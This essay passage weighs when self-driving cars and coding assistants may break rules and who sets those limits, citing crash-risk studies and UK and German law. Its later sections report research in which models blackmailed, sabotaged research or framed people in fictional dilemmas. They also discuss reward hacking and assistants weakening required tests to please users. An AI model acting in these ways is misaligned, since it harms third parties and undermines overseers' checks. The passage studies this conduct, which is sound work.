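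In software, the person giving the instructions may also have made the rule and be free to change it. A programmer who decided that every change to a hobby project needs a test can later decide to skip one. An assistant that refused to skip it would be enforcing the programmer's old preference over the new one, and it's hard to see whom that would protect.

### People outside the car

Most traffic rules have no single owner who can waive them. The driver gains a few seconds from a rolling stop, while much of the added risk falls on a pedestrian who can't intervene and never appears in the takeover log. The Highway Code, as Dagda and colleagues summarise it, gives more responsibility for reducing danger to road users who can do more harm. By that principle, the driver's approval of a rolling stop should count for less than it does in the log. The same applies to code that customers use. An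 employee can't give up customers' security on their behalf, even to meet a close deadline.

The evidence on speed also weakens the case for keeping up with traffic. Kloeden and colleagues (1997) compared cars in casualty crashes in Adelaide with other cars at the same places, where the limit was 60 km/h. The risk of such a crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit and did not clearly increase for slower cars. A fleet could also raise the average speed of traffic. In Göran Nilsson's power model, fatal crashes grow with the fourth power of average speed, so 5% more speed means about 22% more fatal crashes. Later research found a weaker effect on slow urban roads. Neither Kloeden's result nor Nilsson's comes from automated cars, which may react faster than people, though faster reactions don't reduce the energy of an impact at a given speed.

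It is also easy to mistake a convenient violation for a necessary one. For example, the van in the table might have left after 20 seconds. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that is overtaking a long truck when it reaches a no-overtaking sign and has no room to move back. By then the violation is unavoidable, but a car that noticed the sign earlier could have moved over in time. An exception for emergencies should therefore depend on whether the car could have avoided the emergency lawfully. Otherwise, training may reward the car for getting into situations that excuse violations the driver wanted anyway.

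This still allows exceptions but suggests basing them on facts someone can check, such as a blocked lane and a clear view of oncoming traffic, rather than on an overseer's failure to object.

### Who should set the boundary?

Users know best what they find comfortable, but they shouldn't decide how much risk other people bear. A company knows what its system can do, but it constantly hears from customers who dislike waiting. Tesla's rolling-stop setting, for example, let customers opt out of a law that protects other people. Regulators have a better claim to represent people outside the car, though they are slow and can't foresee every situation, such as a blocked lane.

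Two recent laws handle this differently. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to travel legally, which it defines as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This resembles the cap d, with a public body deciding what is acceptable. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a car to bring itself to a safe state if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. The car can then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor. This eventually gets the car past the van, and the supervisor approves the exception instead of a passenger who may be in a hurry.

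The German approach would be too slow for routine speeding or rolling stops, which seems like an advantage. If an exception is too common for anyone to review, the legislature should probably change the rule.

There's a good case for letting users choose how a car drives within fixed limits. Research is divided on whether aggressive drivers want an aggressive car. Schwager and colleagues cite two studies in which both aggressive and defensive drivers preferred a defensive automated car, and two in which people preferred a style close to their own. Age may also affect what people prefer. The studies tested different situations, and many used simulators or put participants in a passenger seat, where fast driving may feel quite different. A company therefore can't safely infer someone's preferred setting from how they drive.

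All 17 Porsche commuters agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less. A car can avoid many of these interventions by adjusting its driving within the law, for example by taking bends and roundabouts faster, but a fixed limit on its speed will still annoy drivers who want to exceed that limit on straight roads. Some may drive manually instead, so the limit can't guarantee that they slow down.

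*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows how one model can offer several driving styles. Training randomly sets the weights on the reward terms for each simulated car and gives them to the policy as input, so the policy learns to adjust its driving to the weights. The terms cover progress, comfort, and penalties for running red lights, speeding and driving the wrong way. A company could turn this into a user setting that lets customers adjust the weights for comfort and progress while the legal penalties stay fixed and high. Tesla's Mad Max profile, by contrast, changes how far over the speed limit the car will go as well as how briskly it drives.

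When a coding assistant works on a project, the project's owner is the natural choice to set its internal rules. A company can enforce its rules by setting up the repository to block any change that fails a protected test, no matter which employee approves it. The assistant's developer should still set minimum protections against harm to outsiders, since neither the programmer nor the company can consent for them.

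### Teaching a language model the reasons

Nobody can build a check for every rule an office assistant might encounter. Anthropic has tried teaching its model Claude why rules matter, hoping it will apply the reasons to new cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

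The starting model misbehaved in 22% of cases, and training it on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered this only to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with added instructions to reason about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. These examples included reasons for the good behaviour, and the rate fell to about 3%. The most effective instructions were to speak up against a rule the model found unjust, argue for changing it, and leave the final decision to people. This is also a sensible way for an assistant to treat a bad project rule.

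A smaller dataset worked better still. In each example, a user asks for advice about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by violating norms or evading oversight, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. This dataset lowered the rate to about 1% and used one twenty-eighth of the text that the dilemma examples needed for a similar result. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, because the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

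The users in this dataset are a lot like a programmer who wants to weaken a test before a deadline. But the model's evaluations measured whether it would do something drastic itself in pursuit of a goal. They didn't include a user who watches the assistant skip a required check and is happy with the result. The model may not treat this as an ethical dilemma. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* also showed that knowing a rule doesn't always lead an agent to follow it.

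It is also unclear whether the lesson would last through training on users' reactions. The improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at making the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in an environment that encourages it. A reward for edits that users keep could encourage this whenever users are content with a weakened test. Kutasov and colleagues write that developers also need rewards consistent with the principles they teach. When the user tolerates rule-breaking, that requires a check that doesn't depend on the user's approval.
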